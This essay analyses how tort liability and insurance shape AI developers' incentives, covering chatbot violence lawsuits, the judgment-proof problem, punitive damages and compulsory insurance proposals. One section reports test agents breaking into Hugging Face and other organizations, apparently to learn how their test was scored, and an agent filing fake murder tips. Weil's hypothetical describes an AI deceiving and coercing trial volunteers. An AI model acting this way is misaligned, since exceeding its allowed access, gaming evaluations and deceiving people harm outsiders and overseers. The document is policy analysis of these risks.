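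In *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in April 2026, OpenAI allegedly had a much more specific warning. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes the plaintiff, who says her former boyfriend stalked her. She says OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and shut his account, but an employee restored it the next day. In November she told OpenAI that he was using ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, took no action. Police arrested him in January on charges that included bomb threats. If she can prove this, OpenAI would find it hard to claim that it could not have identified the victim.

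In other cases, plaintiffs say the chatbot made the user dangerous. The estate of Suzanne Adams filed one such suit after her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her. According to Legal Newsline, the judge who let a separate case over Soelberg's own death continue reasoned that causing a user's suicide and causing a user to kill someone else are different questions. A win for Soelberg's family would therefore not settle his mother's case. Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that the chatbot fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him and getting away with it.

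### What these suits would make a developer change

| Case | Alleged failure | Change that a win would encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Florida State University | Answered questions about weapons and crowds without noticing a pattern | Detecting plans that emerge over a long conversation |
| Tumbler Ridge | Closed an account without telling police, and let the user return | Reporting more threats and blocking new accounts |
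| *Doe* | Restored a dangerous user's account and ignored the victim's report | Reviewing restored accounts and acting on victims' reports |
| Adams | Agreed with a user's paranoid beliefs | Training models to challenge delusions |

These changes would reduce misuse without making a model's answers more accurate. OpenAI's defense in the Florida case is that the answers were correct.

Making developers liable for failing to warn the police could lead them to report too many innocent people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a developer has 500 million users, and 50 of them will commit a serious attack in the next year. If its system flags 80% of those attackers and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users, it will produce 40 correct warnings and about 50,000 false ones. Police would have to investigate roughly 1,250 people for each real attacker. A developer that fears lawsuits might send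 all the names anyway, because most of the burden would fall on the police and the innocent users.

Liability can also discourage developers from monitoring conversations for threats. The Tumbler Ridge and *Doe* plaintiffs have strong allegations because OpenAI's systems flagged the accounts. A company that never reviewed conversations would have no such records. Courts can reduce this problem by judging developers on what they reasonably should have known, the standard *Tarasoff* set for therapists. A law could avoid it by requiring every large developer to monitor for threats and report them. In OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, contrasts such a requirement with letting AI companies regulate themselves.

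Governments are also suing. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of ignoring safety warnings and marketing ChatGPT as safe. Jacobs, in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, quotes the state's claim that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages". Florida is also conducting a separate criminal investigation of the company over the university shooting. A state can ask a court to order changes to the product, and it is less likely than a grieving family to settle in return for money and silence.

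### Insurance pays for carelessness and can attract crime

Liability insurance can cover carelessness, but not the insured's own intentional attacks. California's Insurance Code, for example, bars insurers from covering a loss caused by the insured's "wilful act" but lets them cover negligence. If the shooter in a case like Tumbler Ridge had liability insurance, it would therefore probably pay nothing. But a developer accused of carelessly enabling the attack did not intend it, so its liability insurer might have to pay, as Remington's insurers did, unless the policy excludes AI.

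In principle, such an insurer could do a lot to reduce harm. Trout argues that insurers have more room to do so when the victims are not the company's customers. Customers can abandon a dangerous product, which already pushes its maker to take care, but victims who don't use the product, such as a student shot on a campus by a ChatGPT user, can't apply that pressure. An insurer facing large claims over such shootings could charge a developer more for restoring flagged accounts without a proper review, or refuse to cover it.

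An insurer covering AI misuse has to estimate how often it will lead to a successful claim. The insurer has few past cases to work from and must also predict how judges will treat new ones. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, written for liability insurers, treats rulings such as *Garcia* as critical to assessing the risk of covering AI. Past attacks are also a poor guide to future ones, because criminals look for new methods when developers block old ones.

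For some crimes, insurance makes the problem worse by giving criminals a richer target. Economists call this third-party moral hazard because the insurance changes the behavior of somebody outside the contract. The standard example is ransomware, where attackers lock a company's files and demand money to release them. A company whose insurer will pay the ransom has less reason to refuse.

Suppose an attack costs a gang $50,000 and succeeds one time in ten. If a company without insurance would pay at most $300,000, the gang can expect at most $30,000 per attempt, so it stays away. If an insurer would pay $1 million for the same company, the gang can expect $100,000, so it attacks. An attack is profitable if *qR* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance of success, *R* is the ransom and *c* is the cost of trying. Insurance raises *R*, and AI tools that automate hacking lower *c*. If an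 attempt cost only $5,000, the gang would profit from attacking even the uninsured company. An insurer that set its premiums from past claims would be charging too little after either change.

Some evidence suggests that criminals think this way. In 2021, a member of the ransomware gang REvil told an interviewer that insured companies were among its most attractive targets, and that the gang liked to hack insurers first to get their customer lists. Criminals have reasons to exaggerate, though, and in 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay ransoms. Insurers have also responded by requiring clients to keep backups and use stronger logins. Those requirements work because the client is the criminal's target and suffers along with the insurer.

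Third-party moral hazard applies much less to the shootings. A mass shooter gets nothing from OpenAI's insurance policy, so a larger policy doesn't give anyone a reason to attack a school. The problem matters most for extortion and fraud, where the criminal can collect the money.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 plan for an AI insurance market that insurers "will always struggle to control or price" criminal misuse of AI, partly because of third-party moral hazard. They acknowledge this even though the lead author works for an AI insurer. Insurers can still do something about crime, as the login requirements show, but a developer's insurer has no contract with the criminal and usually none with the victim.

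### Agents that break in without being told to

In 2026 some AI agents did things that would have been crimes if a person had done them deliberately. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated the break-in, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package from one of them had run on 15 systems. Hindustan Times also mentions an agent that submitted fake tips about unsolved murders.

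The victims were outsiders who had not agreed to any test. They probably had to pay staff and consultants to find out what the agents had done, close the security gaps and check their data. The false murder tips probably wasted investigators' time. Hindustan Times says such incidents expose AI developers to large liabilities, but mentions no claim or payment over them. Companies often settle such disputes privately, and a victim that does business with a developer may prefer an apology and some free services to a lawsuit.

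A victim that did sue would find it easier to prove causation than the families in the shooting cases, because no human criminal stands between the developer and the harm. The developer trained the agents, ran the tests and chose how securely to isolate them, and that isolation is meant to protect outsiders like the victim. Like Waymo, the developer built and operated the system, so it can't blame a deployer.

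The economic loss rule is a bigger obstacle, because courts often apply it to negligence claims too, even when the parties had no contract. California's Supreme Court did so in 2019, when it rejected claims by businesses near Los Angeles for income lost because of a huge gas leak. A company that spent $2 million investigating a break-in might also be unable to recover that money unless it could show damage to its property, and courts disagree about whether data counts. The main federal hacking statute allows some victims to sue over losses of $5,000 or more, but it generally applies to people who gain access intentionally, and a developer could say that it never intended the agent to leave the test. A victim might instead argue for strict liability by claiming that testing hacking agents is an unusually dangerous activity, but no established rule puts software tests in that category.

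Several insurance policies might respond:

| Policy | Would it cover an agent's break-in? |
|---|---|
| Victim's cyber insurance | Probably, for investigation, repairs and lost income |
| Developer's cyber insurance | Possibly, if it covers attacks launched from the developer's own computers |
| Developer's errors and omissions insurance | Doubtful for an internal test, which is not a service to a customer |
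| Developer's general liability insurance | Unlikely without an injury or physical damage |
| Developer's directors and officers insurance | Possibly, if shareholders sue the executives over the incident |

If the victim's insurer pays, it can usually take over the victim's right to sue and try to recover the money from the developer. Insurers have lawyers and many similar claims, so they may pursue cases that a single victim would drop. Their success would still depend on the rules about financial loss.

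Insurers should find this risk easier to price than deliberate crime, because an agent that strays out of a test doesn't choose targets by how much insurance they have. An insurer can put the agent in a simulated network, run it thousands of times and count how often it breaks the rules. Hindustan Times reports that insurers already base many AI policies on simulated testing. The simulations could mislead if agents behave differently on a real network. An insurer examining only the model would also have missed the cause of Anthropic's incidents, which happened because somebody had set up the tests wrongly.

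In September, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and two other companies signed a voluntary accord on internal safety controls. According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, says that if employees report a safety problem under the accord, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny cover to the company's executives. That would give executives a personal reason to fix problems they knew about, but also a reason to discourage employees from putting problems in writing.

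### How much of the pressure comes from courts?

The companies responded to the break-ins before any court ordered them to. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. These decisions probably cost the companies more than paying for the victims' repairs would have. Even if victims had no right to sue, a developer whose agents escape would still have to worry about its own security, its customers' trust and the threat of new laws.

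OpenAI's response to Tumbler Ridge is harder to attribute to one cause. In April 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police. Gold reports that the company also described how it was training ChatGPT to recognize plans for violence and how human reviewers decide whether to contact the authorities. That month the first families sued and Florida opened its criminal investigation. OpenAI was responding to a public scandal as much as to a legal claim, and no judge had ruled that it owed the victims anything.

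Lawsuits can also hurt a company without an award of damages. On 3 December, Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT secret. She ordered that most of the passages the plaintiffs had quoted be made public, with exceptions such as instructions for making weapons, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She did not rule on whether OpenAI was negligent, but newspapers can now describe what ChatGPT told a future killer, which may worry customers, investors and legislators. OpenAI also has to pay lawyers in dozens of cases, whatever the outcome.

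A developer's direct financial incentive to prevent misuse depends heavily on how easily victims can trace a crime to its model. Suppose crimes committed with a chatbot's help kill 20 people a year, with damages of $10 million each, and courts make the developer pay in a quarter of the cases. The developer's expected bill is then $50 million a year for $200 million of harm, and a safeguard that prevented half of the killings would save the developer $25 million. Now suppose criminals use the same chatbot to write scam letters that cost 100,000 people $2,000 each a year. The harm is also $200 million, but few victims could find out which model wrote the letter, and courts may refuse to compensate them for a purely financial loss. If one victim in 1,000 recovered the money from the developer, its expected bill would be $200,000, and halving the fraud would save it only $100,000.

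Present law therefore gives developers a substantial reason to act on specific warnings about violence, if at least some of the pending suits survive. It gives them much less reason to prevent fraud, and almost none to worry about what strangers do with downloaded models. A ruling in the Tumbler Ridge cases that OpenAI had a duty to warn would change these incentives the most. OpenAI could show the ruling's effect by publishing how many threats it refers to the police each month, before and after the ruling.

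## Can liability and insurance reach catastrophic losses?

If OpenAI lost every shooting case now pending against it, it could probably pay the damages. An epidemic started with an AI model's help could cost far more than any developer owns. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in health losses in the United States alone. A court could order a developer to pay for a disaster on that scale, but the developer would run out of money before paying in full, and it knows this when it decides how much to spend on safety.

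### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell analyzed this weakness of liability in a 1986 article. A company that pays for all the harm it causes minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is its spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident and *h* is the harm an accident would cause. If its assets *y* are smaller than *h*, it can lose only *y*, so it minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead and spends too little on care.

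Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year, but the developer's is only $5 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Liability gives it a reason to spend at most $5 million a year on removing the risk, a twentieth of what removing it would be worth to society. It would turn down a safeguard that removed the risk but cost $20 million a year.

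The developer has even less reason to make a disaster smaller. If a safeguard would cut the loss from $1 trillion to $100 billion, the developer would go bankrupt either way, so the safeguard saves it nothing. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about a system that kills a million people. Once damages exceed the company's assets and insurance, it has no financial reason to prevent further harm.

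Negligence can do slightly better than strict liability here. Suppose a $4 million safeguard would halve the risk. A strictly liable developer wouldn't buy it, because it would cut the developer's own expected loss of $5 million by only $2.5 million. Under negligence, if courts required the safeguard, the developer would buy it, because doing so would free it from liability and save it the full $5 million. But under either rule, the developer would refuse any safeguard that cost more than $5 million.

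Economists have found that the possibility of bankruptcy can also encourage care. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, which makes care a little cheaper. Trout's 2025 article on insurance notes that this matters less when accidents are unlikely. In our example, the discount on $100 million of safety spending would be one ten-thousandth, or $10,000.

Trout also cites strong evidence from environmental law for the judgment-proof problem, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling. When Texas made drillers provide financial guarantees for damage they might cause, many of the smallest companies left the business and environmental problems became less common.

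Whether today's AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the loss. Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a liability of that size, but that it might bankrupt many start-ups. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but a valuation is not cash, and OpenAI's would probably collapse after a disaster. No company in the industry could be sure of being able to pay a $1 trillion liability.

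### What more money cannot fix

Developers could not compensate for some losses, however rich they became. After human extinction, there would be no court to award damages and nobody to receive them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from scenarios so catastrophic that compensation would not be feasible. A financial incentive to prevent extinction therefore has to cost developers money beforehand.

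Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes. Leung and colleagues draw on criteria for an insurable risk from 1982, which include random losses, a limit on the largest possible loss, and a premium that both insurer and customer can accept. An AI catastrophe could fail all of these, since terrorists choose when to attack and nobody knows how bad the result could be.

An insurer could learn little about the risk of a disaster from years without one. If the annual risk were 1 in 10,000, the chance of 20 years without a disaster would be 99.8%. If it were 1 in 100, the chance would still be 82%. After 20 such years, an insurer could hardly tell these risks apart, yet for a $1 trillion loss the expected annual cost would be $100 million at the lower risk and $10 billion at the higher.

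Developers may also expect the government to rescue them, as it rescued banks in 2008. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly promise to let an essential industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help. If our developer thought there was a 60% chance that a rescue would protect its owners, its expected loss would fall from $5 million to $2 million.

### Weil's punitive damages

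Weil would have courts use punitive damages when something smaller goes wrong, to make developers pay for risking a catastrophe they could never have compensated. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually for malicious or reckless conduct.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into enrolling. Some of them become ill and sue. The system has shown that it will pursue a goal in ways its developer never wanted, and the developer could not have known beforehand that the harm would be so limited.

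In our example, the developer could pay $50 billion of a $1 trillion loss, which leaves $950 billion unpaid. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of that loss, the unpaid part has an expected value of $95 million. Suppose the flaw behind this risk also has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million injury that ends up in court. If the court added $9.5 billion in punitive damages in that case, the developer's expected bill would rise by 1% of $9.5 billion. This equals the missing $95 million, so the developer would have a reason to take full care.

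Weil gives a formula for dividing this bill among several victims:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub>/*C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub>/*E*<sub>A</sub>)

*S* is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and *N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm expected from the system. In the example, *N* is $95 million, *C*<sub>P</sub> is $100 million and *C*<sub>T</sub> is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, so the award is $9.5 billion.

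The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of such an injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E*<sub>P</sub> is 1. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average for all the system's compensable harms. Suppose two people suffer equal losses, one because a system deceived them (*E*<sub>P</sub> of 0.9) and the other because it got a calculation wrong (*E*<sub>P</sub> of 0.1). The first would get nine times as much in punitive damages as the second. Unusually among the proposals, this rewards a developer more for reducing a system's deception than for improving its arithmetic.

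Weil expects *N* and the elasticities to be the hardest to estimate. He suggests that specialists could test whether a model could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. He thinks *C*<sub>T</sub> should be fairly easy, because a jury could add up the compensable harm the system actually did. But in the example, that harm would be $100 million instead of $1 million, and the award would shrink to $95 million. Such a case has only a 1% chance of happening, so the developer's expected bill would rise by less than $1 million. The formula works only if juries estimate the compensable harm that was expected before anything went wrong.

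The smaller case also has to be fairly likely. If its chance were 0.1%, the award would need to be $95 billion. The developer couldn't pay that much, so the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil's own example is a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction. If a court valued 8 billion lives at $10 million each, a millionth of the total would be $80 billion.

Developers might also eliminate the smaller cases and leave the catastrophic risk in place, which is a harder problem. Our developer would pay up to $96 million to remove the 1% chance of a lawsuit, even if the 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster stayed the same. For example, it might train a model to avoid the kinds of deception that people usually notice. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies could have strong incentives to eliminate "warning shots" this way. He proposes giving heavy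 weight to the elasticities. That helps when several kinds of case remain, but if a developer prevents them all, there will be no plaintiff to claim punitive damages.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds legal and practical objections. Awards like these might violate the constitutional right to due process. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy that right, and a punitive award of $9.5 billion on top of $100 million in compensation is 95 times. (Weil could reply that the Court has also considered the harm a defendant might have caused.) Trout also expects estimates to vary wildly from one jury to the next, so a developer might consider hiring good lawyers a safer investment than funding safety research.

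Weil also wants strict liability for these cases, because *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the need to prove negligence as a second gap in current law. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which he would also propose compulsory insurance, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. The report *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends a similar combination. Punitive damages and compulsory insurance may be hard to use together, since several states, including California, don't let companies insure against such damages.

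### Compulsory insurance through a mutual

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying to protect people it could never fully compensate. A law can require it to buy insurance, and Trout compares two ways to write such a law.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few leading developers |
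| Losses covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | None for weapons of mass destruction or failures of critical infrastructure |
| Who may sell the cover | Almost anyone, including the developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong outside insurers |

Trout thinks the broad mandate would achieve little. Insurers would offer cheap, limited policies and wait for claims before working out what to charge, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Under the narrow mandate, waiting for claims would be too dangerous, so the insurer would have to study how a catastrophe could happen.

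Finding an insurer would be difficult. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars, and that hardly any would go much beyond $500 million. Trout estimates that they would charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year.

Trout's solution is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The leading developers would insure one another and could lend the mutual their engineers. They would have a reason to inspect each other, since all of them would pay for one member's disaster. If the developers refused to take part, the government could force existing insurers to form a pool and sell the cover at a higher price.

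The cover itself would hardly affect the judgment-proof problem. Adding $2 billion to our developer's $50 billion would raise the amount at stake in a $1 trillion disaster by only 4%. The cover could even make the developer less careful about a $2 billion disaster, because the insurer would pay for it.

The argument for the mandate therefore depends mainly on inspections and conditions. Trout himself concludes that being judgment-proof isn't the industry's main problem, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He worries more about the race for customers, founders' optimism, and safety research that helps competitors as much as the company that pays for it. A mutual could require the same precautions of every member, so adopting them wouldn't put any developer at a competitive disadvantage.

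But a mutual's owners are the companies it is supposed to restrain. They could agree on weak standards and keep premiums low. A negligence rule could make this worse, because courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Trout points out that a monopoly insurer might then oppose better safety practices, since a customer that adopted them would make all the others look careless. Strict liability would remove that reason, because companies would be liable whether or not they had been careless.

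### What nuclear power shows

Trout takes much of his plan from nuclear power. In the 1950s, private insurers wouldn't fully insure reactors, and utilities wouldn't build them without coverage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to solve this problem. Trout and colleagues say the present nuclear liability system has three layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
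| First | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | All reactor operators together | $13 billion |
| Third | Government | No fixed amount |

Operators pay for the second layer only after an accident whose costs exceed the first layer. Each operator then owes a share for every reactor it runs, even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant. The third layer is less certain than it looks in the table, because the law limits what the industry owes to the first two layers and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims of a larger accident.

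The insurers also help monitor plant safety. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the first layer of coverage, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and uses their findings to set premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs its own inspections. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs as a result.

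It's hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurance, because federal regulators also license and inspect every reactor. The United States has never had an accident big enough to test the system. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and nobody has ever had to use the second layer. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima disaster would cost about 12 trillion yen, or over $100 billion. The first two American layers would have covered about an eighth of that.

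Trout proposes holding AI developers strictly liable when a model causes a catastrophe or easily could have. The liability would be exclusive, so victims couldn't sue the deployer or the company that supplied the chips. This would reduce litigation and let insurers concentrate their money on a few policies. Trout would also cap damages, arguing that a cap far above $200 billion would lead developers to do less without making them more careful. But if a model could cause a $1 trillion loss, doing less might be the right response. Shavell considers it an advantage of strict liability that it discourages activities that remain dangerous however careful people are.

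The comparison with nuclear power is weaker in other ways. About 95 American reactors share the second layer, at nearly $140 million each. Five AI developers would have to pay $2.6 billion each to raise the same sum. Most utilities also had local monopolies when they began inspecting one another, so sharing a safety lesson didn't help a competitor take their customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their training methods closely.

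Trout and colleagues discuss a stronger version of shared liability, in which other developers would pay whatever a bankrupt developer still owed. If four other developers had $50 billion each, the total available in our example would rise from $50 billion to $250 billion, a quarter of the loss. Each developer would have a strong reason to stop a reckless competitor, but a careful company could go bankrupt because of a model it had never seen.

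### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can also get money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which they already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put, say, $1 billion in a trust and earn a high rate of interest. If the disaster specified in the contract happens, the insurer uses the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back. Because the money is already in the trust, the insurer doesn't have to worry that the investors won't pay.

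Some people hope to infer from the bonds' prices how dangerous investors think AI is. If investors wanted 5% a year more than a safe bond pays, they would presumably put the annual chance of losing their money at about 5% or less. A developer that had to pay investors more after a worrying safety test would have a reason to fix the problem.

Trout and colleagues doubt that the prices of catastrophe bonds would be so informative, because AI companies know much more about their models than investors do. Somebody would still have to assess the risk before investors could price it. The bonds are also expensive for the insurer and provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. They would be useless for measuring the risk of extinction, because investors would have no reason to ask for extra interest to cover losses in a disaster they expected to kill everybody.

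### The government as insurer of last resort

Insurers can withdraw cover suddenly after a disaster, which is one argument for government support. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they excluded terrorism from many policies. Trout and colleagues report that these exclusions stopped major construction projects and grounded commercial planes, because lenders required cover that nobody could buy. They warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars if it set off a similar panic.

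Congress responded to the attacks with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. After each insurer has paid a deductible, the government now pays 80% of the remaining insured losses from a large attack, and it charges nothing in advance. Insurers returned to the market, but Trout and colleagues call the program a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They prefer the nuclear system, which has made a modest profit for the government.

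A government backstop for AI could subsidize risk in the same way. If the government covered all losses above $20 billion for free, developers would keep the profits from a risky model while taxpayers bore most of the cost of a disaster. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state support could lead to a "race to the bottom" in AI regulation. The paper finds that few scholars want the state to pay for all losses, except where a government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

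Trout and colleagues reply that taxpayers already bear this risk, and that the government could require better security and charge premiums in exchange for an explicit promise to cover it. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

Trout (2024) proposes a government insurance program that is meant to avoid the subsidy by charging developers for the risk they create. Every developer that trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run. For our developer, a fee of $95 million would cover the missing expected loss. The fee would work even for extinction, because the developer would pay before the disaster and no court would have to collect damages afterward. Trout acknowledges that the program would then effectively be a tax on risk.

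The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers' own. To encourage honesty, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 40% of experts say a risk is above 1 in 10,000, but on average they had predicted that only 25% would. Those who gave that answer would earn a reward. The theory is that people tend to see their own honest opinion as more common than others expect, so reporting it gives them the best chance of a reward. Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees, so the government could ignore a company's answers when calculating that company's fee.

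Honest experts can still be wrong, and nobody could check their estimates against actual disasters. If they thought the risk was 1 in a million, the fee would be less than $1 million. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. The fee might also have the same flaw he finds in the nuclear program, which based its charges on a reactor's maximum power and so gave operators no reward for running it carefully. He recommends basing AI fees on computing power. Unless the government also adjusted the fees for each developer's precautions, they would reward developers for building smaller models but not for making them safer.

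Trout would spend part of the revenue on safety research, through a matching formula that favors projects with many supporters. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the total, so a project would get $9 million if one developer gave it $9 million, but $81 million if nine developers gave $1 million each. This would help fund research that every developer needs but would prefer others to pay for.

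### Can insurers price and monitor the risk?

The mutual and the backstop both depend on someone being able to judge how dangerous a particular developer is. The law scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurers, expect insurers to have great difficulty pricing the risk at individual AI companies, where they have far fewer claims to learn from than cyber insurers had.

Trout accepts much of this criticism but argues that rough prices would still be useful. An insurer that knew only how large a developer was and who used its models could charge more for wider use. This wouldn't reward careful developers, but it might slow the release of dangerous models. An insurer can also require a precaution without knowing exactly what it is worth, as cyber insurers did with stronger logins.

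The history Trout reviews is mixed. Insurers have priced nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths fairly well because they knew about those dangers and only had to estimate their size. They did worse with dangers they hadn't thought of, such as the September 11 attacks and the long business closures of 2020. Trout adds that governments didn't foresee these either. That is a fair defense of insurers, but it is a poor reason to rely on them for AI, whose worst failures may be ones nobody has imagined.

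Monitoring may be even harder than pricing. Inspectors can examine a nuclear reactor whose design stays the same for decades, but a developer can change a model several times during a one-year policy. The insurer would need ongoing access to unreleased models and to the developer's security arrangements, which the developer would rather keep secret. A mutual insurer would have better access than an outsider, but its inspectors might work for the developer's competitors.

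Some critics also fear that private insurance would replace public regulation. Legislators might decide that insurers had the problem under control, and the government might never hire the experts it needed. Trout thinks the two can support each other. Car insurers, for example, promoted airbags and then lobbied for a law to require them. He also says that private inspection works better when companies expect the government to step in if it fails, so legislators would have to keep that threat credible.

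Scholars disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects that limited role because he thinks liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. But without punitive damages or something similar, liability gives our developer only a twentieth of the incentive it needs. A regulator could order the developer to install the $20 million safeguard, but only if the regulator knew the safeguard existed.

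### What state legislatures have proposed

American states have done more to make developers disclose catastrophic risks than to make them pay. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of our developer's $50 billion. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on disclosure and fines. Neither law requires developers to carry insurance.

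California's SB 813, as its sponsor proposed it in 2025, would make it harder to win damages. State-approved private organizations would certify AI models, and certification would give the developer a defense against suits over injuries and property damage. If that defense defeated 80% of claims, our developer's expected loss would fall from $5 million to $1 million. Certification could make up for this weaker incentive only if the organizations demanded precautions that developers wouldn't otherwise take, but they might compete for customers by being lenient. Trout and colleagues warn against this kind of exchange, in which a developer gets "blanket immunity" for meeting a standard.

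Other bills focus on audits, including Illinois's SB 315, which applies to large developers. California's AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state and meet rules on independence, but it doesn't require any developer to hire one. Audits could give insurers and courts better information, but they don't change how much a developer owes after a disaster.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from claims over the largest disasters, including those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in 2026 and Anthropic opposed it. A Rhode Island bill from 2025, S 358, would instead make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who don't use their models.

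| Measure | Effect on what developers owe victims |
|---|---|
| Rhode Island S 358 | Adds liability |
| California SB 813 | Reduces liability for certified models |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Removes most liability for the largest disasters |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits, not damages |
| California AB 1405 | None; it regulates auditors |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | None; they require disclosure and impose fines |

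The Price-Anderson Act also limits what companies owe, but in return it provides more than $13 billion to compensate victims of a nuclear accident. SB 3444 would provide no fund for victims. It would also leave insurers little to cover, because a company doesn't need liability insurance for harm it can't be sued over. If our developer met the bill's conditions, liability would no longer give it a reason to spend even the $5 million.
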